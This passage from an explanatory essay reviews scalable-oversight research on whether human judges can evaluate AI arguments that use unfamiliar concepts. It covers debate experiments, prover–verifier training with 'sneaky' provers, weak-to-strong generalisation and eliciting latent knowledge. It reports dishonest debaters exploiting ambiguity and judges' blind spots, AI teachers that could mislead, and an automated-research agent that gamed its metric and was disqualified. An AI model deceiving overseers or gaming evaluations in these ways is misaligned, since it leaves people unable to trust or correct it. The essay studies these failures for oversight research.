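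Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the two positions have in common for AlphaZero. But the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four after. So people may be able to learn part of a concept from examples even when nobody can write a usable definition of it.

The study is small, and the improvement could have other causes. The puzzles in the final test may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have just learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions when they trained weaker versions of AlphaZero, but not when they taught the grandmasters. They also scored answers against AlphaZero's moves, so a grandmaster who picked up one of its recurring mistakes would have scored higher.

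Even if the lessons caused all of the improvement, the grandmasters still missed more than half of the final puzzles. Judges in a debate with several levels of sub-claims need to be much more reliable than that. A judge may face an easier task than finding the best move on a full board, but the study didn't test that.

Teaching also takes time that a debate is supposed to save. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk about the project, Kim (2023) said that coaches sometimes spend weeks, months or even years teaching players at this level one new thing. The researchers chose champions because they were the people most likely to grasp AlphaZero's concepts. Kim said that the champions never learned some of them, and she thinks that other machine concepts may be impossible for humans to learn with their current intelligence. She suggests that people choose which concepts are worth learning,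 because there are too many to learn them all.

### Inventing words for machine concepts

Chess players could manage without definitions, but a judge usually needs words to follow an argument. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words, both for human concepts that machines lack and for machine concepts that people lack. They accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but expect such descriptions to be long and cumbersome. They also doubt that better models will close the gap automatically, since a model that surpasses people has probably learned things people don't know.

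Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues later added new words to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025). To teach it a word for single-sentence answers, for example, they gave it many requests for such answers, paired with suitable replies. Training changed only the numbers that represent the new word. They did this for seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, using the new word moved the model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples.

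They then asked the model what each word meant. To test a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. The descriptions worked well on average, producing 83% of the change, but some were poor. One word, which made the model use "like" very often, produced the full change, but the model's description of it produced only 32%.

Some of the synonyms the model suggested made no sense to people. One synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of the model's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

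In a debate, two AIs could agree on what a term means while the judge reads it differently, and neither would have a reason to object. Testing a description on a model doesn't rule this out, because "lack" partly passes that test. A better test for debate would be whether people can use the description to sort new examples correctly. The experiment also used concepts people already had, so the results don't show whether a model could describe a concept that is new to them.

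### When the AI under review is also the teacher

An AI could adapt its teaching to each judge. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes models that track what a user knows and misunderstands, and offer help over a conversation. Such a model might record that a user had never heard of gravitational waves. Judges could learn much faster this way than by studying examples alone. But a model can also use its record of what a judge misunderstands to predict which mistakes the judge is likely to miss.

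Teaching the judge the missing concepts can make a debate workable when the concepts have manageable definitions, many debates use them, and someone can test whether the judge has learned them. Teaching is much less reliable when the AI whose claim is in dispute chooses what to teach. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* warns that having an AI explain its own alien concepts adds another point of failure, because the AI could easily lie or mislead.

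The lessons could mislead even if every statement in them were true. Suppose Alice teaches the judge about the same enzyme, using only examples between 10 and 40 degrees. The judge will predict new cases in that range almost perfectly, but will confidently give the wrong answer if the debate is about 60 degrees. Before the lesson, the judge might at least have admitted to not knowing. A test Alice wrote using the same range wouldn't reveal the problem.

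Bob can help by adding examples that Alice left out, provided the judge can confirm them. The judge's task is harder if Alice and Bob disagree about what the concept should cover, because the judge must then choose between two teachers in a subject they have just introduced. Bob may also share Alice's blind spots if developers trained both from the same model.

It would be safer for people to learn the important concepts from several sources before a dispute begins, and to take tests that neither debater wrote. Such tests are easy to make in chess, because players can try a new idea against a strong opponent and see who wins. A concept in economics or AI safety may have no such quick test. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* describes the danger that, if overseers don't gain access to what a model has learned, the model may suggest plans that look good to them but have serious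 consequences they can't foresee.

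## Do other oversight methods need people to follow the reasoning?

Debate is only one form of scalable oversight, so a judge who lacks the concepts needed to judge a debate might do better with another method. Some alternatives still require a person to follow part of the reasoning. Others let people ignore all of the reasoning, but people then need good reason to believe that the AI learned what its developers intended.

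### Breaking the work into parts

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. A person and a model produce answers together, and the model then learns to produce them alone:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives these to copies of the current model.
2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the hard question.
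3. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person uses the improved model as a helper for harder questions.

If the person splits every question into five, after six rounds one answer from the model stands in for 5^6, or 15,625, of the original small answers. Nobody has to read them all. But at each level a person has to know how to split the question and combine the answers, which requires understanding the concepts used at that level. As in debate, using only familiar concepts may take too many steps to be practical. Mistakes can also build up, because a model that learns a wrong answer in one round helps answer questions in the next. The 2018 experiments used simple algorithmic tasks and had a program split the questions, so they don't show how well people would do.

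Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the same year, splits up the evaluation of the work. Developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate an AI's output, and use its predictions to train the AI. When the output becomes too hard for people to rate, AIs trained on easier tasks help them. To rate a chip design, for example, a person might use one helper to simulate its speed, another to estimate how hot it gets and another to look for security holes. The person doesn't need to follow the design, but has to know which qualities make a chip good and whether the helpers have tested for all of them.

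Both proposals rely on many small judgements adding up to a sound verdict. Ought (2020), a non-profit research organisation, tested this with people and no AI, using Roger Ebert's film reviews:

1. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false.
2. The expert built a case for the claim, even if it was false, from sub-claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against it.
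3. Participants who hadn't read the review judged single steps of the case without seeing the rest.
4. The claim passed only if every step passed.

With the best settings for combining the judgements, the verdict was right for 69% of 49 claims, compared with about 50% for guessing. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and three other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. Participants often disagreed widely about the same step.

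Participants had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed under one setting. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, so the case looked complete. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. In other cases the evidence was spread over whole paragraphs, and no short quotation conveyed it.

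This was a small exploratory study, and Ought's own staff wrote the claims. Even so, its results are discouraging for methods that split up an argument. The cases averaged only about four steps and used everyday concepts, so unfamiliar concepts can't explain the errors.

### Asking an AI for critiques

People can have an AI point out flaws in an argument without splitting the argument into parts. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that evaluators found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. Someone with a good critic only needs to understand the criticised passage and its concepts well enough to decide whether the objection is right, instead of searching the whole argument for flaws.

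Some critiques are easy to confirm. For example, if a critic had questioned the output limit in Epoch's test of GPT-6 Astra, a reviewer could have raised the limit and rerun the experiment. But an objection that a proof misuses a theta lift is no easier to judge than the proof's own claim. If the critic finds no errors, that is reassuring only if people know how often it misses real ones.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on solutions in which experts had marked the errors. On difficult medical questions, the best model identified the real error in 80% of the flawed solutions, and a clinician did so in 34%. So AI critics can already find errors that an expert would miss.

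The models did much worse when an argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as correctly calling a program faulty but blaming the wrong line. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of these arguments, compared with 77% of those that reached the wrong verdict. Human experts managed 26%. The experts often disagreed about what the error was, so some cases may have been ambiguous.

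Newer models would probably score higher, but the result also matters for how developers train critics. If they reward a critic whenever it correctly calls a solution flawed, it gets the same reward even when it blames the wrong step. Recchia and colleagues point out that most oversight experiments have measured only whether the judge's verdict was right. A critic or judge could do well on that measure by using rough cues that stop working on harder problems.

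### Training models to write checkable solutions

In prover–verifier training, developers reward a model for solutions that a weaker model can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on school maths problems with known answers. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. Each round of training worked like this:

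1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. In a "helpful" role, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. In a "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.
4. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, became training material for the next verifier.

The sneaky solutions became harder to catch. In one problem from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution correctly found that Shawna is 9 but gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one misstated Shawna's age as five times Aliya's and reached 75 with no arithmetic errors, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted it.

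Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When they trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on those solutions as on ones from before the training. When the prover went through prover–verifier training instead, people could judge its helpful solutions as well as they could judge solutions from before training. But its accuracy rose only half as much, to about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on correctness. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax.

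Solutions written for a small model were also easier for people, which is encouraging, but the size of the verifier mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate but its solutions were also hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have helped.

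They suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for checking. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system from two small models. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the rewritten solutions on 56.9%, so rewriting lost almost no accuracy. Their version of the original method reached only 22.3%. The rewritten solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check them more easily.

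Without special training, more accurate models don't reliably show their working more clearly. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models. They cut each piece off at various points, gave the beginning to small models, and measured how often the small models could reach the right answer from there. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th of the 12 on this measure. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help the small models slightly less (a correlation of −0.39). There were exceptions, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which was among the most accurate models and also the most helpful.

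With prover–verifier training, people don't need to know how the prover found its answer, but they still have to follow the solution it presents. Where several solutions exist, the training favours those with concepts the verifier can handle. If every practical solution needs a concept the verifier lacks, the prover can only become less accurate or learn to be convincing in some other way. A small model is also an imperfect stand-in for a person. It may have been trained on textbooks about theta lifts and still make mistakes in arithmetic, so most people might not be able to follow a proof it can check.

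### Training a strong model on weak labels

In weak-to-strong generalisation, people don't have to follow any solution. They label examples as well as they can, and developers train a stronger model on these labels, hoping it will learn what people meant without copying their mistakes. This could work if the strong model already distinguishes, say, secure code from insecure code. The labels then only have to indicate which distinction people care about, which they can do even if some are wrong.

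Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to study this in 2023, with a small model in the role of the people. They measured the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) ÷ (C − W)

Here W is the weak supervisor's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels, and C is the accuracy of the strong model trained on correct labels. If W is 60%, S is 70% and C is 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

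In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion in picking the better of two chatbot replies. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then reached 0.97 in five days.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best new method, when applied to other tasks, had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming. The runner-up reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on programming worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, performance rose by 0.5 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

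So a strong model can learn nearly everything from a weak supervisor in at least one small test, but nobody can yet count on it. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked and see the PGR each time. People supervising superhuman AI would lack this advantage, because calculating a PGR requires the correct answers. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified the entry after people inspected the method.

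Real people may also be harder to learn from than a small model, because many of them make the same mistakes. A strong model is trained on a large amount of human writing and may predict people's beliefs very well. If people's labels are wrong in predictable ways, a model that learns to reproduce human beliefs will fit those labels better than one that learns the truth.

### Reading out what a model knows

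The Alignment Research Center described this difficulty in its 2021 work on eliciting latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report the information it has, even when people can't check it. In the main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI might detect the theft through other sensors while people still see a diamond.

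Suppose developers train a "reporter" that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions about the vault. They want its answers to reflect the information in that state, but it could learn to predict what someone watching the camera would say. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever the camera shows the truth. When the picture is in place, the people labelling the training examples will say that the diamond is there, so training on their labels favours the wrong reporter.

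A working reporter would be very useful to a judge with a concept gap, because the judge could ask whether the diamond is still there without understanding the thief's method or the AI's reasoning. The judge would still have to understand the question.

Researchers have tried to find such a readout without any human labels. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues published in 2022, starts by giving a model the same question with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no". It then looks for a measurement p of the model's internal activity, between 0 and 1, that makes this total as small as possible:

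(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The total is zero if p is 1 for one answer and 0 for the other. Truth fits this description, but so do many other properties. Suppose the question is whether 7 × 8 = 54, and the prompt mentions that a teacher thinks so:

| What p measures | p(yes) | p(no) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is true | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the teacher agrees with the answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

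Nothing in the formula favours truth over the teacher's opinion, so the search may find whichever stands out more inside the model.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that a range of methods can pick up on features other than correctness. The researchers took pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no factual answer, as about maths.

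The study also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training on questions people can answer and hoping the result carries over to harder ones. A readout trained only on which of two numbers is larger did surprisingly well at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. In a model with 70 billion parameters, it ranked a malicious command as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a model with 8 billion, it did so only 67% of the time. No method was reliable on all the tests. Better results may be possible, because the study used 2024 models and left out methods that retrain the model.

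Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had more success with retraining. Their program searches for labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other, then trains the model on them. The resulting model could tell which of two blog posts a man had written 80% of the time, as often as a model trained on correct labels, while people were right 60% of the time. They also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, although it was worse at maths and coding.

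They also built a task the method couldn't do. The model had to choose the better of two poems, where "better" secretly meant that the poem mentioned the sun, and it did no better than chance. This is unsurprising, since the model had no information about the preference, but it shows that these methods can only bring out a concept that already stands out to the model. If an AI has no clear concept matching what people mean by "safe", these methods can't get a useful answer about whether a plan is safe.

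### How can people tell whether it worked?

With weak labels or a readout, nobody has to follow the AI's argument for a particular answer. People do need to know that the training or the readout generalised so that the answers are true even on questions they can't check. With a Lean proof, by contrast, people can ignore the system that produced it.

Testing the method on questions with known answers can't distinguish a readout of the truth from a readout of what people would conclude, however many questions we use, because the two agree on every question that people answer correctly. Testing the two enzyme models only between 10 and 40 degrees has the same weakness.

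A more informative test uses questions that the labellers get wrong but someone else can answer. The blog posts are a good example, because the bloggers had stated their gender. Researchers can also hide information from the labellers, have experts check beginners' labels, or ask about conjectures just before a Lean proof settles them. If a method keeps giving the right answer when its labellers are wrong, that is evidence it isn't just copying their answers.

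Such tests still cover only questions that somebody can answer. The poor results in tests by Canavan and colleagues suggest that the remaining questions may differ in ways that matter. The researchers warn that a method for detecting illegal behaviour that people would miss could be failing without anyone knowing until it "fails catastrophically". Their experiments also didn't cover an AI that deliberately interferes with the readout.

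Researchers could trust a readout more if they understood why it tracks the truth, for instance by tracing how the model forms and uses the internal signal. That might be easier than following every argument the model makes, because one explanation could support many answers. But the explanation would itself be a scientific claim about an AI system, and people would need some way to check it.

### What people must understand for each method

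With every method, people have to understand the question they want answered. The other requirements differ:

| Method | Argument | Concepts | AI system and its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The disputed parts | Those in the disputed parts | Whether the debaters are well matched |
| Iterated amplification | How to split questions and combine answers | Those at every level of splitting | Whether the model learned the combined answers |
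| Recursive reward modelling | How the helpers' reports bear on quality | Those in the reports | Whether the helpers are reliable |
| AI-written critiques | The criticised passage | Those in the passage | How often the critic misses errors |
| Prover–verifier training | The solution as presented | Those in the solution | Whether the verifier is a good stand-in for people |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | None | Those needed to label examples | Whether the model learned what people meant |
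| Eliciting latent knowledge | None | Those in the question | Whether the readout tracks the truth |

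## How well do human judges do in experiments?

Theorems about debate can't show how often people will get the final question right, so since 2019 researchers have tested this by asking people to judge debates about questions with known answers. People usually do better with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser who may be lying. But nobody seems to have shown that they do better than they would by simply believing a good model's own answer.

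### Physics puzzles for non-experts

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates in which people played the part of future AIs. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out what happens to the water level. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.) One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say in *Writeup* that they chose these puzzles partly because judges find the concepts in them unfamiliar and confusing.

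The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Early tests used paid online workers, who tended to rush. The team then brought in very smart, motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. They also broke problems down into claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer.

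Unfamiliar concepts made dishonesty easier because it was hard to refer precisely, in 250 characters, to something the judge had never heard of. This left room for the deliberate ambiguity described earlier.

Barnes and colleagues' physics debates are the closest early test of judging science without expertise, but they don't show how much accuracy falls when judges lack the relevant concepts. The team dropped its plan for statistical comparisons so that it could find and fix failures faster. Evasive debaters and ambiguous wording could have misled even judges who knew the physics.

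### Judges who couldn't read the story

Later researchers hid a text from the judge, which made the gap in knowledge easier to control. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science-fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. Two debaters read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could stop whenever they liked, but lost a few points for each extra round. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and most were on New York University's debate team.

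Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates. When they heard from only one expert, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, they were right 74% of the time. The debates were also about a third shorter. But when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of sessions with one expert. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for the two formats to produce different results.

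The next year, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find an advantage for debate with AI debaters. Human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of sessions with a single AI. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better after debates.

The mistakes in both studies suggest that better debaters would help. In debates between people, 46% of the judges' errors came after the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In the AI debates, the honest side often chose poor quotations. When judges questioned a single expert instead, their most common mistake was failing to get the key evidence from an expert who was hiding it, and a more skilful expert would hide it better.

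*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of tasks, with language models weaker than the debaters standing in for human judges. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Without a hidden text, the results were mixed. This matters for judging science because a good quotation can supply the information a judge lacks when a text is hidden. A judge who sees the right passage of a story understands it at once, but most people wouldn't understand a quotation from a paper on theta lifts.

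### The choice of comparison

In consultancy sessions, a single expert defends an assigned answer. Michael and colleagues designed them as a worst case of training on human approval, in which a model learns to sound right whether or not it is. Zhang and colleagues note that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a similar position to the judge's. But an ordinary chatbot gives its own answer rather than an assigned one, and on most questions it is right much more than half the time.

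How good a score is depends on how well a judge would do by always believing the model. In a consultancy, such a judge will be right 50% of the time. In an open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to defend, the same judge will be right as often as the model. A debate that gives 84% accuracy is therefore better than believing a model that is right 75% of the time, but worse than believing one that is right 95% of the time.

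*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) adds another comparison, double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither side sees or replies to the other. If debate does no better than double consultancy, the judge benefited from hearing both sides, not from the replies.

| Comparison | What the judge gets | What a win for debate would show |
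|---|---|---|
| Answering alone | Only the question | The debate gave the judge something useful |
| Consultancy | A case for one assigned answer, wrong half the time | Debate protects against a dishonest expert better than questioning that expert does |
| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, with no replies | The replies help |
| Open consultancy | The model's own answer and its case for it | Debate is better than asking the model directly |

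Comparing debate with consultancy makes sense for someone worried about a model that deliberately deceives people. But someone deciding whether to hold a debate or just ask the model needs a comparison with open consultancy. Most human studies of debate have used ordinary consultancy, so their results are little help with that decision.

### Judges with opinions of their own

People who judge scientific claims often have some idea of the answer beforehand, which almost no judge in the story experiments did. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims related to COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, which uses a single adviser, lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy lowered accuracy more among people with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

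The most recent experiment with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), tested people on ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between two statements, for example that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had produced a record 59 megajoules of energy, or that it had failed to produce any plasma. The person then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

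| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then discussion among judges | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The voting results reuse judgments from the other debate groups. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, as people in that group were already right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and before discussing it. Confidence ratings were more useful than discussion, because people were right 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. However, only 28% of judgments were that confident.

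The statistically significant improvement for single judges is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because Carro and colleagues compared each group with its own starting point, and the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group. After the sessions, the debate group was nine points ahead, but with roughly 90 judges in one group and 80 in the other, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Several human studies favor debate over consultancy, and their agreement is stronger evidence than this result.

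Open consultancy would have been a strong baseline in this experiment. Carro and colleagues gave the same task to AI judges, and Gemini 3 Flash chose the true statement 93% of the time before reading any debate. A person who asked Gemini and believed its answer would have done far better than any of the human groups.

Debate itself helped the AI judges less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may have been due to chance. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat consultancy only when the AI judge was above a certain level of ability. Experiments with AI judges are much cheaper than experiments with people, but these results make them a poor substitute.

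### Advice that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared oversight methods with open consultancy. It began with a well-known 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered more questions correctly than either the people or the model alone. The result looked like evidence that people could catch a model's mistakes by questioning it.

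The transcripts suggest a simpler explanation for the factual questions. People may have answered when they knew the answer and believed the model when they didn't. Conversations that led to a right answer had 4.5 human messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those that led to a wrong one, and people did best when they sent no messages. Harder questions could also explain the longer conversations. But if the simpler explanation is right, the advantage will shrink as models come to know everything their users know.

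Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers told people that the model was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side.

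| Who answered | Right |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |

People who only talked to the model did significantly worse than they would have by always accepting its answer. Those who also read both arguments did about as well as the model. In an unplanned analysis, these people were more often right in the cases where the model was wrong.

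Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them still answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together useful information by asking in different ways. That is real oversight, but Recchia and colleagues point out that it wouldn't work against a model that was consistently wrong or good at lying.

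The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to research when checking its answer. For example, one Lojban question depended on which of two words means "cry" in the sense of weeping, and GPT-4's list included looking up both.

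The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts judged only 39% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Ten other people who did the same research without seeing an AI answer also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but a group of ten is too small to show that the AI's answers did harm.

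When GPT-4 was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident again after doing their own research. This happened even among later participants, who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. People's explanations show that many became more confident because they found nothing to contradict the answer. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Someone who doesn't know the law of evidence may read the rule that refutes the AI without realising that it does.

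Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. The October 2026 experiment doesn't change that, because its human judges faced only ordinary consultancy. Recchia and colleagues also say that their results apply to simple methods, not to debates with several turns. Both of the models they used are now old.

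Newer models make open consultancy harder to beat. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and a judge catches half of its mistakes but also rejects 5% of its right answers. The judge's accuracy is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.9275,

or about 93%, which is worse than accepting everything. That judge might still be worth having if the mistakes were much more costly than the false alarms, as they could be when the question is whether a drug or an AI system is safe. Experiments that report only overall accuracy can't show this, so they should also report how often judges were right when the model was wrong.

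### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Suppose a judge rejects an AI's medical advice because the patient's age looks wrong, when the mistake is actually a drug dose. The verdict is right, but the same judge would probably accept another answer with a wrong dose.

When a question has only two possible answers, judges can get many right by guessing. If every judge either worked out the answer or tossed a coin, the fraction who worked it out would be twice the accuracy minus one. That is 68% for the story debates, where accuracy was 84%, and 15% for the October 2026 experiment, where it was 57.6%. These figures are rough because real judges also get misled, but they show that a score slightly above 50% establishes little.

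To find out whether judges reject answers for the right reasons, researchers need flawed solutions in which an expert has marked the flaw. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, supplies about 2,400 examples that experts judged reliable:

- solutions to medical exam questions, with experts' notes on any errors
- step-by-step solutions to graduate-level science questions and university mathematics problems
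- arguments about whether a Python program solves a given problem
- answers on law, surgery and Lojban, which experts marked sentence by sentence

Each example can be scored on whether the judge correctly calls the solution sound or flawed, and on whether the judge names the same error as the expert. The second score can be low even when the judge is an expert, because experts usually missed the real flaw in arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason.

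Marked errors would also help researchers understand why debate gets worse on harder questions, if it does. Recchia and colleagues describe two possibilities. Judges might make more mistakes that favour neither side, which would slow training. Or debaters might increasingly win with false objections, which would make training reward dishonesty. Accuracy could fall by the same amount in both cases, but the winning objections would point to nonexistent errors only in the second.

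Some evidence from AI judges suggests that false objections are a real danger. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues rewarded one AI for persuading a judge to adopt the true solution when its opponent had offered a flawed one. The AI learned to do this only slowly, and learned considerably more easily to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. They also note that they measured only the accuracy of the final answer, so a model could score well with faulty reasoning.

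None of the human debate experiments described here scored judges on whether they identified the flaw. This would be easy to add, though experts would have to mark the flaws first.

### Missing facts and missing concepts

Most judges in these experiments could have answered correctly with more information, more time or more skill. Those who answered questions about science-fiction stories needed to read the stories. Those who judged claims about fusion needed a search engine, because anyone can look up the Joint European Torus and learn in a minute that it produced plasma.

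The questions on law and surgery came closer to testing a concept gap. One participant had trouble fully understanding a legal question even after researching it, and sided with the AI because it was usually right. But Recchia and colleagues didn't test which concepts each participant understood, and they mixed these questions with others that participants could answer with a dictionary. The OpenAI team deliberately chose physics puzzles that confused its judges, but many of them rely on ideas such as density, which a good teacher could explain in an afternoon.

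People have judged questions that involved unfamiliar concepts, but none of these studies separated the effect of lacking a concept from that of lacking facts, time or skill. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises the concern that a judge may be unable to tell truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond what the judge can reason about. It also notes that whether people are good enough judges is still an empirical question.

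### An experiment that would test a concept gap

Researchers could test this with judges from one field and claims from another. For example, economists could judge the claim that a certain crystal conducts electricity on its surface but not inside. They can understand the claim, but the argument for it may depend on the topology of the crystal's electron bands, an idea few economists have come across.

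The experiment could work like this:

1. Physicists write true and false claims whose answers they know from unpublished measurements or calculations, so that nobody can look them up.
2. A separate group of economists tries each claim with all the relevant data, a glossary and an hour to think. The researchers keep only the claims on which these economists do no better than guessing and physicists are reliably right. If a glossary is enough, the claim involves missing vocabulary and doesn't belong in the experiment.
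3. Two copies of a model debate each remaining claim in front of a new economist. Either debater may teach the judge a concept, with definitions, examples and exercises.
4. The researchers plant mistakes in some of the lessons, including some by the debater who is defending the truth. Otherwise, a judge could do well just by siding with the better teacher.
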